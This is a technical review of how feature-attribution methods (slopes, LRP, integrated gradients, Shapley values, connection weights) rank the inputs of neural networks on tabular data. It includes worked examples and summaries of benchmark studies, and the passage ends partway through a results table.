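Any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases, because x is the only input and the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Yet raising x increases g1 and decreases g2. If the method is also linear, the same problem occurs in models with many columns, because adding the same functions of other columns to g1 and g2 leaves the score for x at 1 in both models.

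Suppose an analyst uses the score to decide whether raising the input near this row would raise or lower the output. In the worst case, the chance of being right when the output rises plus the chance of being right when it falls is at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin. The result also applies to recourse, which means advising someone how to change an input to get a different decision.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that bend between the baseline and the row. Neural networks can easily meet this condition, but not all of them do. A one-input ReLU network without biases, for example, cannot represent g2. The argument also needs a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest. If the baseline for g2 were x = 1.9 instead of 0, the contribution at x = 2 would be −0.1, which has the right sign. Higgs and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Lorenz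 system. When they drew the baselines from nearby states, the pattern of Shapley values resembled that of the slopes.

The theorem limits what someone can learn from scores that satisfy both requirements, as those from integrated gradients and Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

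*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that the test is unfair to Shapley values because it examines a neighbourhood, while a Shapley value describes a single point. It argues that the more serious limit is that one number per input cannot show interactions. The objection is right about what the score means, since x accounts for an increase of 1 over the baseline in both functions above. But it also implies that the score does not show direction, which is what many users want to know.

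*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as unsurprising because nobody expects a linear summary to describe a highly nonlinear model. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions and a positive result for scores given to groups of inputs. However, the sign can mislead even when the function is not highly complex, as with g2, which has only one bend between the baseline and the row.

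Slopes are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient succeeds where these methods fail, provided the neighbourhood is small enough, but it is hard to know how small it must be. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the gradient is uninformative if all we know about the function is that it is differentiable. An explanation is informative, in their sense, if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions still possible once the prediction is known. A slope at one point fails this test because the function could bend immediately beyond it.

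The two results are compatible. If a differentiable function has a nonzero slope at a point, the slope gives the right direction in some neighbourhood of that point, but you can't tell from the slope how large that neighbourhood is. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient becomes informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be low. Alternatively, the explanation can come with a guarantee that it holds throughout a stated region.

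For a ReLU network, an analyst can find such a region by checking where the next neuron switches on or off. In Row A, with the other inputs fixed, the slope of −1 for x3 holds for every value of x3 below 2, where the second hidden neuron switches off. The slope of 3 for x1 holds for every value of x1 above −0.67, where the first hidden neuron switches off.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn what raising x3 by 0.5 would do in Row A, we can run the network again with x3 = 1.5. The output falls from 3.6 to 3.1.

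## How do scores for single rows become one ranking?

Slopes and relevance scores belong to single rows, and a table may have thousands of them. To rank the columns, an analyst has to condense each column's scores into one number. According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), most global scores are averages of scores for single rows. But there are several ways to average. The mean and the root mean square, which NeuralSens computes for slopes, work for relevance scores too. For N rows in which a variable has the scores s, three other common summaries are:

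mean absolute value = (sum of |s|) / N

average rank = the variable's average position when each row's scores are ordered by size

top-k frequency = the share of rows in which the variable is among the k largest by size

The function f = x1² + x2 shows how gradients and relevance scores differ. The two inputs are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1. The gradients are 2·x1 for x1 and 1 for x2. The relevance scores, computed as gradient times input, are 2·x1² and x2.

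| Summary | Slope, x1 | Slope, x2 | Relevance, x1 | Relevance, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 1 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Average rank | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Top-1 frequency | 62% | 38% | 57% | 43% |

Every summary except the mean slope ranks x1 first. The positive and negative slopes of x1 cancel in the mean, as in the NeuralSens example. The relevance of x1, 2·x1², is never negative, so it doesn't cancel, but the mean relevance of x2 is zero. If we instead measure contributions relative to the average output, as Shapley values do, both variables have a mean contribution of zero.

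In a classifier, positive and negative scores cancel less in the plain mean if each row's scores explain the class predicted for that row. Evidence for "yes" in a "yes" row and evidence for "no" in a "no" row then both count as positive. A regression has no predicted class to set the sign, so a variable's positive contributions in some rows can cancel its negative contributions in others.

### How much weight large scores get

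The mean absolute value and the root mean square belong to one family. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, use a setting α to control how much the largest slopes count:

α-mean = ((sum of |s|^α) / N)^(1/α)

The α-mean is the mean absolute value when α = 1 and the root mean square when α = 2, and it approaches the largest slope in the table as α grows. If a variable's α-mean is the same for every α, its slope has the same size in every row. If the α-mean rises steeply with α, the variable matters much more in some rows than in others. Pizarroso and colleagues argue that deleting variables based on α = 1 or 2 could remove one that matters only in a small critical region.

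They illustrate this with 50,000 simulated rows of Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3. The slope for X3 has a low root mean square, but its maximum exceeds that of X2. The example also shows why the maximum is risky. The slope of a cube root grows without limit near zero, so the maximum depends on how close to zero the nearest row falls. Moving X3 from −0.001 to 0.001, across the steepest part of the curve, changes Y by only 0.02.

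Averaging ranks instead of scores limits the effect of extreme scores and gives every row the same weight, but it discards the size of the scores. If x1 scores 10, 1 and 1 in three rows and x2 scores 2 in each, x1 has the larger mean (4 against 2) but x2 has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). Top-k frequency discards even more, since a variable that always ranks just below the cut-off gets zero.

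### When slopes and relevance give the same ranking

In a linear model, the two kinds of score must agree under certain conditions. Take f = constant + sum of b·x.

1. The slope of variable i is b_i in every row, so its mean absolute slope is |b_i|.
2. Its relevance relative to zero is b_i·x_i, so its mean absolute relevance is |b_i| times the mean of |x_i|.
3. Suppose all inputs have a mean of zero, the same SD and the same shape of distribution. The mean of |x_i| is then the same number c for every input.
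4. Every mean absolute relevance is therefore c·|b_i|. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the two rankings are identical.

For normally distributed inputs with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, c is 0.80. The inputs may be correlated, because the proof treats each column separately. Standardising alone is not enough, because the columns' distributions can still have different shapes. A column that is −1 in half the rows and 1 in the other half also has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, but its c is 1. If its coefficient is 0.9, mean absolute relevance ranks it above a normal variable with a coefficient of 1 (0.90 against 0.80).

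For centred inputs, the root mean square of b·x is |b|·SD whatever the shape of the distribution, so equal SDs are enough for it to rank the inputs by the size of their slopes.

### A rare variable reverses the order

Many tables contain yes/no columns that are almost always "no", such as one recording a rare illness. Let f = 5·r + x, where r equals 1 in 1% of rows and 0 in the rest, and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1.

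| Summary | r | x |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope | 5 | 1 |
| Mean absolute relevance | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Root mean square relevance | 0.50 | 1 |
| Average rank by relevance | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| Mean absolute relevance where r = 1 | 5 | 0.80 |

The slopes rank r first because switching it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 5. Mean absolute relevance ranks it last because r contributes nothing in 99% of the rows. For the few people with the illness, though, r usually contributes by far the most. A report could show both facts by giving the average over the rows with r = 1 beside the average over all rows.

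Part of the reversal comes from the units. The SD of r is about 0.1, so its slope per SD is 0.5, and the standardised slopes also rank it second. But the shape of the distribution can reverse the order even when the inputs are standardised. If the coefficient of r were 20, the standardised slopes would be 1.99 for r and 1 for the other input, while the mean absolute relevance would be 0.40 for r and 0.80 for the other input.

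### A mean absolute score of zero

It seems safe to drop a variable whose mean absolute score is zero, because its score must then be zero in every row. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that this is wrong for the usual form of Shapley values, which mixes values from different rows. The problem fits in a table of four rows, with the function f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²):

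| x1 | x2 | Output | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals x1 in every row of the table, yet x1 always scores zero. To compute the score, the method also evaluates combinations that are not in the table, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 1, where the output is −3. In the second row, the effect of x1 in combinations from the table exactly cancels its effect in the others.

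Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by shuffling each column separately before computing the scores. The rows then include the missing combinations, and the mean absolute score of x1 over all rows is 0.5. They proved that if a variable's score is zero over all such combinations, the function does not depend on that variable there. A small average likewise limits how much the predictions can change without the variable. However, the ranking then partly reflects cases that do not exist.

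### Relevance aggregation

Grisci, Krause and Dorn (2021), in *Relevance aggregation for neural networks interpretability and knowledge discovery on tabular data*, designed a summary for LRP scores. It works as follows:

1. Compute the relevance of every input in every row, using the logit of the predicted class or, in a regression, the predicted number.
2. Take absolute values and divide them by the largest in the row.
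3. Average each input's scaled scores over the rows of each class.
4. Average the class scores to get one score per input, and sort.

For Row A of the example network, step 2 turns the basic LRP scores of 0.6, 4 and −1 into 0.15, 1 and 0.25. Without this step, rows with large outputs would dominate the average, a problem mainly in regression. But the step also gives a row in which no input contributes much the same weight as any other.

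Averaging by class first keeps a large class from outweighing a small one. In a table of visits to a shopping website, 84.5% of the visitors bought nothing. The number of product pages viewed scored 0.09 for these visitors and 0.38 for the buyers, and its overall score was 0.18. Weighting each class by its number of rows would have given about 0.11.

The choice of mean also affects the ranking. Grisci and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies L values and takes the L-th root, because outliers affect it less. But a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so with basic LRP the rare variable r would score zero overall because it is absent from some rows.

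Their LRP rules usually avoid this. They used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in the hidden layers and the squared-weight rule at the inputs, which ignores the inputs' values. In the linear model f = 5·r + x, the squared-weight rule divides every output between r and x in the ratio 25 to 1. After scaling, r scores 1 and x scores 0.04 in every row. Relevance aggregation with these rules therefore gives the same ranking as the slopes, with the rare variable first, unless the analyst standardises the columns beforehand.

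### Tests with known relevant inputs

Grisci and colleagues tested the method on simulated tables in which they knew which inputs mattered. In the XOR task, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and the other 48 inputs are random. They ran this task as both a classification and a regression. The three-class task has five informative inputs among 1,000, and another regression task has four among 100.

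Selection accuracy is the share of the truly relevant inputs that rank at the top, for example in the top five when five inputs are relevant. The comparison included decision trees and two filter methods, which score columns without a trained model. One filter, the Kruskal–Wallis test, checks each column for differences between classes. The other, mRMR, selects columns that are informative but do not repeat each other.

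| Method | XOR, classes | XOR, regression | Three classes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance aggregation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Decision tree | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| mRMR | 0.00 | | 0.80 | |
| Kruskal–Wallis | 0.05 | | 0.94 | |

The XOR task is almost impossible for a method that examines one column at a time, because the values of each relevant input, taken alone, are equally common in both classes. The large gap on this task shows the advantage of starting from a network that has learned the interaction. In the three-class task, where single columns are informative, the gap to Kruskal–Wallis was small.

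The tests did not compare relevance aggregation with gradients or with a simpler average of LRP scores. A network that has learned XOR must rely on the two relevant inputs, so the mean absolute slope might also have found them. The results support relevance aggregation as a way to find relevant inputs, but they do not show that it is better than sensitivity analysis.

Grisci and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on what the network has learned. In the three-class task, rankings from trained networks and from networks with random weights had a rank correlation of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 995 of the 1,000 inputs are irrelevant and their order would be mostly noise in any case.

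A more direct test was to set inputs to zero in order of their scores. Zeroing the top-ranked inputs quickly ruined the predictions, while zeroing the lowest-ranked ones could improve them.

### One categorical variable, several columns

Neural networks take numeric inputs, so analysts usually turn a categorical variable such as fuel type into one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column for the row's category and 0 in the others. A ranking can list these columns separately, which helps to compare categories, or combine them into one score for the variable. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) sums the columns' weights. Grisci and colleagues average the columns' scores to keep the result between zero and one and avoid distortions from different numbers of categories.

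Whether to drop the signs before or after combining the columns also matters. Suppose petrol adds 3 to the output, diesel adds 0 and electric subtracts 3, and the three types are equally common. The contributions relative to the average, b·(x − 1/3), are:

| Car | Petrol column | Diesel column | Electric column | Signed sum | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
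| Diesel | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Electric | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 3 |

The prediction for a diesel car equals the average prediction, so the car's fuel type should contribute zero. The signed sum is zero because −1 and 1 cancel, while the sum of sizes is 2. Here the cancellation is correct because both columns describe the car's fuel type.

The number of categories distorts the scores from the other options. Splitting petrol into ten equally common kinds with the same effect would change no prediction. For a petrol car, the signed sum would stay at 3, but the sum of sizes would rise from 3 to 4.8 and the average size per column would fall from 1 to 0.4. Summing sizes therefore favours variables with many categories, and averaging sizes penalises them. It is better to add the signed contributions within each row, take the absolute value of that sum, and then average over the rows.

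Slopes for one-hot columns can also change when the predictions don't. Adding 10 to all three coefficients and subtracting 10 from the constant changes the slopes to 13, 10 and 7, but every prediction and the signed sums in the table stay the same. For a sensitivity score, the analyst can instead switch the row to another category and compare the outputs.

With Shapley values, even the signed sum can be wrong. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) both show that the value of a group of columns generally differs from the sum of the columns' separate values. Suppose the output is 1 only if x is 1, the column for category A is 0 and the column for category B is 1. The baseline has x = 0 and category A, and the row has x = 1 and category B. If each column switches separately, all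 three switches are necessary and each gets one third, so the category gets two thirds. If the two category columns switch together, the category and x get one half each, as they would with the original, unencoded variable.

### Rankings by class

Relevance aggregation also produces a ranking for each class. These are the four inputs with the highest overall scores in one network trained on the three-class task:

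| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Input D ranks first for class 0 but only fourth overall. When Grisci and colleagues removed inputs in the order of one class's ranking, the predictions for that class worsened most, so the differences between the rankings were not just noise in the scores.

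One weakness is that the method groups rows by their true class but explains the logit of the predicted class. The networks in this task reached an F1 score of only 0.69 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Each class average therefore includes many rows whose scores explain a different class.

For a regression, Grisci and colleagues split the rows by the target value. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) instead treats each row's scores as a weighted ranking and groups rows with similar rankings, regardless of outcome. This can reveal subpopulations for which the network relies on different variables, even when it makes the same prediction for them.

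### Selecting variables and retraining

Analysts also use rankings to discard columns and train a new model on the rest. Ullah, Rios and colleagues (2020) suggested this in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, after applying LRP to tables of credit card fraud and customer churn. Grisci and colleagues tested it by training a support vector machine, a different type of model, on the top-ranked columns. They kept ten columns for breast cancer and five for the shopping data. For a Brazilian school exam, they measured the model's error in predicting maths scores.

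| Columns used | Breast cancer (F1) | Shopping (F1) | Exam (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.905 | 0.669 | 7,564 |
| Top by relevance aggregation | 0.956 | 0.777 | 6,355 |
| Chosen by decision tree | 0.843 | 0.763 | 6,128 |
| Top by Kruskal–Wallis | 0.812 | 0.780 | |

Selecting columns by relevance always worked better than using all of them, but it was clearly the best method only for the breast cancer data, which had 54,676 columns and 151 rows. Grisci and colleagues computed the scores on test rows. Testing the new model on those same rows may give too favourable a result, so ranking the columns on training rows alone is safer.

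Some selection procedures use the plain mean, even though positive and negative scores can cancel. In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) detect faults in a simulated chemical plant. They average the signed LRP scores over the correctly classified training rows and remove every variable whose average is below a small fraction of the highest, starting with 1%. This also removes any variable with a negative average, however large its magnitude. After each removal, they retrain the network and compare its accuracy on validation data, which gives some protection against losing a useful variable.

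Hinterleitner, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Feature Selection and Interpretability in AI Regression Tasks Through Feature Attribution*, average each variable's integrated gradients over the rows, using a baseline of zeros. They then group the averages into clusters and drop the variables in the lowest cluster. They report that the averages reproduced the order of the coefficients in a simulated linear model with 86 variables, 28 of them irrelevant. But in a linear model, each average is the coefficient times the variable's mean, so the averages can recover the coefficients only if the variables have similar, non-zero means. If the variables were standardised, every average would be close to zero.

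Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, compute the absolute value of each input's mean score and the mean of its absolute scores, and keep only inputs for which both are high. They worked with time series, not tables, and removed 80–90% of the data while keeping accuracy comparable. Requiring both values to be high favours inputs that are influential and consistent in sign. If the scores are slopes, this could discard an input like x1 in f = x1² + x2, whose slope changes sign.

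The highest-ranked columns are also not necessarily the best set to select, because they can contain much of the same information. In the shopping data, the number of product pages viewed ranked second by relevance. Filter methods had ranked it low because it is strongly correlated with the top-ranked column, the average value of the pages visited. The network used both, but a new model might do just as well with only one. The relevance score describes how much the original network used a column. Retraining without that column tests whether the others can replace it.

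## Which methods recover the right ranking when the answer is known?

In a 2003 ecology paper, *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven ways to rank a network's inputs. Their network predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat characteristics. They judged partial derivatives the most useful because this method gave the most complete results, and put one-at-a-time profiles second. Perturbing the inputs and reading importance from the network's weights both ranked the variables well but gave unstable results. Classic stepwise selection, which adds or removes inputs and tracks the error, came last.

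Nobody knows how much each habitat variable matters to trout, so this comparison could not show which ranking was correct. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made that objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and instead simulated data with known numerical relationships. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Only connection weights consistently ranked every variable correctly. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

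### Two formulas that use only the weights

Both methods calculate a variable's importance directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer, where w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j and v_j is the weight from that neuron to the output.

**Garson's algorithm:** importance of i = sum over j of |w_ij| / (sum of |w| for neuron j) · |v_j|, divided by the total for all inputs

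**Connection weights:** importance of i = sum over j of w_ij · v_j

For the example network, whose two hidden neurons receive 3·x1 + x2 and x2 − x3, they give:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Connection weights | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Garson's algorithm uses absolute values, so it does not show the direction of an effect, as *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* notes. The connection weights method keeps the sign. It also extends to deeper networks, for which *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* multiplies the weights across the layers. The R package that Beck describes in *NeuralNetTools* offers both methods.

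The connection weights equal the gradient in Row A because, in Row A, both hidden neurons are on. When x3 rises from 1 to 3, the second neuron switches off and the gradient changes to (3, 1, 0), but the connection weights stay the same. The chain rule multiplies each path by the slope of the activation function, which both formulas leave out. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out that connection weights equal the model's linear coefficients if the activations are linear.

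With ReLU, the omission can ruin a ranking. In these three small networks, the inputs range evenly from −1 to 1, and each cell gives the score of x1 and then x2:

| Network | Garson | Connection weights | Mean absolute slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + 0.1·ReLU(x2) | 95%, 5% | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0.05 |
| ReLU(x1 + 4·x2 + 10) − ReLU(4·x2 + 10) | 10%, 90% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| ReLU(x1 + 2) + ReLU(5·x2 − 10) | 50%, 50% | 1, 5 | 1, 0 |

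The first network outputs the absolute value of x1 plus a small term. Its two paths from x1 have opposite weights, which cancel in the connection weights method even though the two neurons are never on together. The second network outputs x1, because its two neurons are always on and the terms in x2 cancel. Garson's algorithm misses this cancellation because it ignores signs. In the third network, the neuron that receives x2 never switches on, but Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method both count its weights. The slopes rank the inputs correctly in all three networks.

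Connection weights should therefore rank inputs well when a network is close to linear over the range of the data. The 0.92 is good evidence that they work for relationships like those Olden and colleagues simulated, but it does not apply to networks with peaks or thresholds. The comparison also predates LRP and the other propagation methods.

### Four groups of methods

Koenen and Wright tested newer methods on simulated tables. They sort the methods into four groups by what the scores measure, and illustrate them with a network trained on this outcome:

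Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

X2 has a mean of 2, which makes the differences easy to see:

| Group | Methods | Score for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Gradient, its absolute value, SmoothGrad | About 1 in every row |
| Contributions from a built-in baseline | Gradient times input, LRP | Under the basic rule, X2 itself, so 2 on average |
| Contributions from a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | X2 minus its baseline value |
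| Contributions relative to the average prediction | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | X2 − 2, so 0 on average |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baseline rows, just as DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores. Koenen and Wright group the two methods as Shapley-based because both approximate Shapley values.

For the main tests, they generated data from a sum of separate effects:

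Y = constant + sum of β·g(x) + noise

The function g sets the shape of a variable's effect, which is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and β sets its strength. The variable's true contribution in a row is β·g(x), apart from a constant that depends on the baseline. Koenen and Wright trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers and scored each variable on 1,000 test rows. They then correlated each variable's scores with its true contributions across those rows.

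Correlation is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale, so it allows a fair comparison of methods with different baselines. But it can't test a ranking, because multiplying all the scores of one variable by ten could move it from last place to first without changing any correlation.

The measure also puts slopes at a disadvantage. For a linear effect, the correct slope is β in every row. A constant cannot correlate with anything, so the correlation reflects only small errors in the fitted slopes. For an effect of x² with x symmetric around zero, the correct slope is 2·x, which has zero correlation with the contribution. Slopes can therefore be correct and still have a low correlation here, because slopes are not contributions, as Koenen and Wright also say.

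### Scaling and encoding

The first test used 12 variables of equal strength and repeated each setting 200 times. For continuous variables, Koenen and Wright compared unscaled inputs, standardised inputs, and inputs divided by their largest absolute value. The unscaled variables had means between −2 and 2.

With standardised inputs, most methods in the last three groups agreed closely on linear effects. Gradient times input and LRP with the basic or epsilon rule became less accurate and less stable as the effects became less linear. The other two scalings made this worse, probably because the zero baseline is then no longer the average case. With each column's mean as the baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT avoided the problem and performed about as well as the Shapley-based methods.

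For variables with 4 or 12 categories, the researchers compared one-hot encoding with three alternatives. Label encoding numbers the categories in a single column, dummy encoding omits one of the one-hot columns, and binary encoding writes the category's number in binary digits. With 12 categories, one-hot encoding takes 12 columns, label encoding 1, dummy encoding 11 and binary encoding 4. They added up the scores of each variable's columns.

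Label encoding harmed the methods with a zero baseline, which treat category 0 as the reference. Otherwise, the choice among common encodings made little difference to most methods. The alpha-beta rule was an exception, and its scores resembled guesses for nonlinear effects and dummy-encoded variables. Slopes were often negatively correlated with the true contributions of categorical variables.

Part of the error in this test may come from the networks. They explained about 92% of the outcome's variance when the effects were linear, but only 57–60% when the effects had jumps and 37–48% with 12-level categories. Some of the unexplained variance is noise that no model could predict, but a network may also have learned the wrong shape for an effect. An accurate score for that network would then differ from β·g(x). *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that true attributions derived from synthetic data are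 trustworthy only for handcrafted models, whose workings are also known. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures, because all methods explained networks trained in the same way.

### Weak, medium and strong effects

In the second test, four of the 12 variables had a strength of 0.1, four had 0.4 and four had 1. Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks and standardised the continuous inputs.

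Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods followed the true contributions in all settings. They did so more closely for strong effects than for weak ones, as we should expect, because a network also learns weak effects less accurately. Shapley-based methods were generally the best for weak and medium effects. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule and its DeepSHAP version did especially well on binary and categorical variables.

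Gradient times input and basic LRP came close to the truth for linear and partly linear effects. For effects with jumps, their correlations with the truth were only moderate, even for strong variables. This fits the errors gradient times input makes on curved functions such as x². The alpha-beta rule was moderately accurate on linear effects and unreliable on the others.

The correlations for plain slopes were scattered around zero for continuous variables and strongly negative for binary ones. Koenen and Wright suspect that the negative correlations come from unusual interpolation around 0 and 1, the only two values these variables take in training.

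### Finding 10 relevant variables among 20

The third test comes closer to testing a ranking. Only 10 of the 20 variables affected the outcome. In each test row, Koenen and Wright ranked the variables by absolute score and calculated the F1 score, which here is the share of the 10 relevant variables that appeared in the top 10. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. They repeated this 500 times and varied the amount of training data.

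Slopes now did very well. Plain gradients separated the two halves almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical variables, even with little training data. Gradients and especially SmoothGrad also did well on nonlinear effects, although SmoothGrad had trouble with categorical variables, probably because its noise was too strong for them. The next table sets this beside the second test:

| Method | Reproducing contributions | Finding relevant variables |
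|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Failed | Very good, with little data too |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | Good for linear effects, moderate for jumps | Poor for nonlinear effects |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Good | Clearly weaker than the Shapley-based methods |
| DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Good, and best for weak effects | Most reliable overall, especially with RevealCancel |

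When the effects were nonlinear and training data was plentiful, the Shapley-based methods overtook the gradient-based methods. They also did better than SHAP, a standard approximation of Shapley values that uses only the model's outputs.

The reversal occurs because a variable's contribution vanishes when the variable is near its baseline, while its slope does not. Suppose a relevant variable has a slope of 1 and an irrelevant one has a slope of 0.1 because the network fitted some noise. The two variables are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1. Ranking by slope gives the right order in every row. Gradient times input reverses the order in about 6% of rows, mostly those in which the relevant variable is close to zero.

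Averaging the absolute contributions over the whole table would remove those errors, since the means are 0.80 and 0.08, again in the right order. Koenen and Wright ranked the variables within each row and then averaged the F1 scores, so their test probably understates how well contributions work in a global ranking. The test also checks only whether relevant variables rank above irrelevant ones, not whether strong variables rank above weak ones.

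It is less obvious why the Shapley-based methods beat integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as baseline. Koenen and Wright suggest that a single baseline shifts the scores enough to disturb the ranking, or that averaging over many baselines brings the scores of irrelevant variables closer to zero. Both explanations require some nonlinearity in the network, because all four methods would give the same scores in an exactly linear one.

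None of the three tests included correlated variables or interactions. These omissions matter because it is unclear which of two correlated variables a network will use, and when variables interact, part of the output cannot be attributed to any one of them alone.

### Nonlinear problems with decoys

In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) tested problems in which variables matter only in combination or have a nonlinear effect. In the ring task, a row was positive if its first two inputs, plotted as a point, fell on a ring. In the XOR task, the class depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was above 0.5. Two more tasks combined these patterns, and one also included a noisy sum of two other inputs. Each dataset had 1,000 rows, and random decoys raised the number of inputs to as many as 2,048.

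They averaged the absolute scores over held-out rows and counted how many of the p relevant inputs ranked in the top p. These are the average percentages over all table sizes:

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 | 56.1 |
| Gradient times input | 26.5 | 54.5 | 35.8 | 55.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 | 55.3 |
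| DeepLIFT | 24.2 | 53.0 | 34.6 | 55.3 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 23.5 | 52.3 | 35.4 | 55.3 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| Guessing | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

(The last row follows from the table sizes. The smallest tables contain only relevant inputs, so even a random order scores 100% there.)

The methods for neural networks are almost tied, and on the ring task they barely beat guessing. The networks are the likely cause, because with more than 32 inputs in the ring task they predicted the class little better than chance, and no attribution method can find a pattern that the network has not learned. Passemiers and colleagues also say that feature selection and model quality depend on each other. The tie is therefore weak evidence of which method is most accurate for a well-trained network.

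The set-up also made a tie more likely, because all the inputs had the same distribution and were centred at zero before training. Under those conditions, mean absolute slopes and mean absolute contributions give identical rankings in a linear model and may give similar rankings in a nonlinear one.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, found both ring variables every time because each variable alone carries some information about the class. In the XOR task, a single split on either relevant variable leaves the classes as mixed as before, so the tree-building procedure has no basis for choosing that variable first. LassoNet, a network that selects its inputs during training, did best on XOR, with 81.8%. Relevance aggregation found both XOR inputs among 50 in every run of its own test, which suggests that LRP can detect such interactions once a network has learned them.

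A fifth table was simulated from a causal network in which 7 variables influenced the outcome and others were only correlated with it. Most attribution methods placed one of the 7 causes in the top 7 (14.3%). Gradient times input reached 19.0%, but that is only two more hits over the six test folds (8 out of 42 instead of 6). The random forest reached 21.4%.

### Do newer tests confirm the pattern?

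Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly confirm the 2024 results. They support the advantage of Shapley-based methods over gradient times input, including on data with interactions. They do not settle whether slopes are as good at finding relevant variables when interactions are present. The study of the Lorenz-63 system compared slopes with contributions on equations that multiply variables, but it used a different reference for each family of methods, and each family did best against its own.

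Interactions should cause gradient times input the same trouble as curvature. One of the eight functions in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) shows why:

f = x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4

Take a row with x1 = 0.8 and the other three inputs at 0.5. The output is 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.55.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
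| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.55 |

Gradient times input credits the whole product of x3 and x4 to each of them, which ranks both ahead of x1. Integrated gradients splits the product equally between them, as Shapley values would, and ranks x1 first. The equal split is a convention, though, because neither x3 nor x4 would add anything if the other were zero.

The same benchmark includes an XOR task and a product of three variables, and runs every test twice. In the first run, the method explains the true function, so any error comes from the method. In the second, it explains a model fitted to noisy data, such as a small neural network, and the additional error comes from the fit. This separation would have made the results of Passemiers and colleagues easier to interpret.

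Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested several methods on three-class tables with 20 standardised inputs, of which only five or six were informative. In the interaction task, the class with the highest of three scores wins, and the scores contain products such as x0·x1 and x3·x4. The nonlinear task mixes squares, sines, cosines and one product. Katakam ranked the variables within each correctly classified row and calculated the Spearman correlation with the true order, averaged over four repetitions:

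| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
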